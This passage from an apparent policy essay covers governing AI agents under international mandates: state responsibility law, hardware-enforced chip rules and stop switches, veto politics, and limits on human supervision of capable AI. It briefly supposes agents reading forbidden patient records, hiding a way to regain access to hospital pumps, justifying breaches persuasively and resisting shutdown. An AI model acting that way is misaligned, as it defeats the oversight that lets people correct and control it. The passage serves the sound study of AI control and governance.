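A mandate should therefore use technical barriers wherever it can. A hospital could give the agent a password that opens only the listed machines and expires after the visit, and keep patient records on a separate network. Barriers can fail too, as they did before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so the hospital would also need alarms that the agent cannot switch off. A password cannot enforce limits that depend on judgement, such as making only necessary repairs, so a hospital engineer could approve each doubtful repair before the agent makes it.

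### When an agent's act counts as a state's act

If an agent reads patient records anyway, the host government will want to know which state is responsible. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute conduct to a state in several situations:

- A state organ, such as a health ministry, acts (Article 4).
- A person or entity uses governmental powers that the law has given it (Article 5).
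- Someone acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11).

Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when its organs, or entities using its governmental powers, exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in that capacity.

Lawyers disagree about whether software can fit these categories. The Commission's commentary says an act of a state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* emphasizes the word "some", because people choose the agent, configure it and give it a goal, and that might be enough human action. It also argues that an agent depends completely on the state that supplies its computing power and can switch it off. Just Security takes the opposing view and warns of a gap in responsibility.

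The disagreement seems less serious when a ministry runs the agent itself, because the decision to deploy it is plainly an act of the state. It matters more if the ministry hires a company whose agent reads the records despite instructions not to. If the law has given the company governmental powers, Article 7 makes the state responsible. If the company is an ordinary contractor, a court might have to decide whether reading the records was part of the job or went beyond it. The clause proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* would avoid this argument by attributing the agents' acts to the deploying state.

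Even if an AI agent's act is attributable to a state, the state is responsible only if the act also breaches one of its obligations. If the treaty flatly forbids reading patient records, reading them is a breach whatever the state intended. If the treaty only requires reasonable care, a state that tested the agent thoroughly might not have breached it.

Different rules apply if an international organization runs the AI agents. The Commission's 2011 articles on international organizations treat the conduct of an organization's organs and agents as the organization's own. They define an agent as a "person or entity" charged with one of the organization's functions, which may fit software more easily than the International Court's 1949 definition, "any person". If a member state lends the organization a team and its AI system, the organization is responsible for their conduct where it has effective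 control over that conduct.

Membership alone does not make a state responsible for what an organization does, but a member may be responsible if it accepted responsibility, led the injured party to rely on it, or used the organization to avoid its own obligations. International organizations are hard to sue, so a treaty that gave the AI agents to a joint body would need a claims panel, as a Security Council mandate would. The treaty would also need a promise from the members to pay if the body could not.

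### Signatures, licences and stop switches

States could also share control through the chips that run the AI. *Part III* of a series on AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an added security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could refuse computations that broke an agreed set of rules. It would accept new rules only if every member of a group, probably of major states or blocs, had signed them with a secret digital key.

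The rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would then lock unless the approvers had signed new rules or extended the old ones. All the approvers would have to agree to new rules, but a majority could extend the old ones, so that one government couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The expiry date also helps with the reverse veto, since no single approver could keep old rules in force.

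Rivals would need to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If 1,000 chips had been doctored, examining one in every thousand chips would give inspectors about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

A chip could also require a signed operating licence, which governments could withhold to stop the system. MacAskill would give each founding country a similar stop switch. Each state should be able to stop the repair agents' work on its own networks without stopping it everywhere. Stopping the cooling fleet should transfer control to a simple backup controller that reduces the releases gradually.

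Chips can check some limits much better than others. A chip could confirm that it was running the approved repair model, but it could hardly determine whether a repair was necessary. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar problem with misuse, which often depends on what someone does with the results of a computation. Shared hardware would therefore only supplement the hospital's own controls.

### Why major states would demand a veto

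The approvers could decide by a large majority instead of unanimously, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this. If new rules needed seven of ten votes, the other states could outvote a state that held three. They might then slow down the type of chip it uses most or make it share its technology. That state would therefore demand a fourth vote, which would let it block any change. Other major states would reason the same way, so a small group of states would probably each end up with a veto. Smaller countries could share one signature.

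A veto would make it harder for one bloc to use the rules for its own political ends. But it would also let the government most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules could be, and agreement might come too slowly for a fast-moving technology. Aarne and Petrie write that a state unsure whether it would be in the minority might accept majority decisions as a check on whichever state became too powerful.

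A repair mandate could limit the damage from the veto by allowing it only against proposals to widen the AI system's powers, like the cautious version of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause. Major states might tolerate making restrictions easier to adopt if these applied only to the repair programme and not to their other chips.

Even a state with a veto might cheat. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, two rivals each value keeping an AI agreement at 1 and winning an unrestricted race at 1.5. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and a race has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Cheating is worthwhile only if 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheater's chance of winning is more than 1, so that chance must be above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

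Hardware rules could increase the temptation to cheat. A government that secretly found a way around them could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and it could veto any change that would lift those restrictions. Under an agreement that relied only on inspections, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that inspections alone might be more stable, although inspections would not physically stop anyone from breaking the rules.

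### Whether people could supervise a more capable agent

All these arrangements assume that people can tell when the agent has gone wrong. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that institutions have always depended on rulers and the people they rule having roughly comparable minds. Parliaments can supervise central banks because they can understand what bankers do, at least with expert help. An AI far more capable than people would understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

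Rost applies six tests to a superintelligent AI with limited authority: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limited scope and institutional resilience. Such an AI fails four of them. Better design could perhaps fix the failures of scope and resilience. The other two are more fundamental, because people could not follow the reasons for the AI's decisions or effectively contest the actions of something permanently more capable than they are. Its failures would also spread, since the separate checks all rely on the same human ability to notice problems. An AI good enough at law might justify a breach so skilfully that no lawyer could find the flaw in its argument.

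Even if supervisors cannot follow an AI system's reasoning, they can often check its results. If the system repairs a hospital's drug pumps, for example, the hospital can see whether the pumps still work. A small program can also verify a mathematical proof that the repair leaves the dosing unchanged, however capable the system that wrote the proof. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people do not need an explanation of every output to accept an AI system's authority. Published principles, short written reasons for important decisions and a real chance of review may be enough. The system would also have a narrow task, and its mandate would lapse unless people renewed it.

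This reply works only where people can recognize a bad result in time. An agent could hide a way to regain access to the pumps that engineers would not find for years, and the proof would cover only the properties people had thought to specify. Letting the mandate expire also does not help if the agent can resist being switched off. The parties would do better to start with agents whose repairs human engineers can still inspect, and to require new consent before using much more capable ones.

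The cooling controller would be harder to judge by results, because distinguishing its mistakes from ordinary weather might take decades of rainfall records. The parties would have good reason to choose a controller simple enough for scientists to check, even if a more capable one was expected to produce better harvests.
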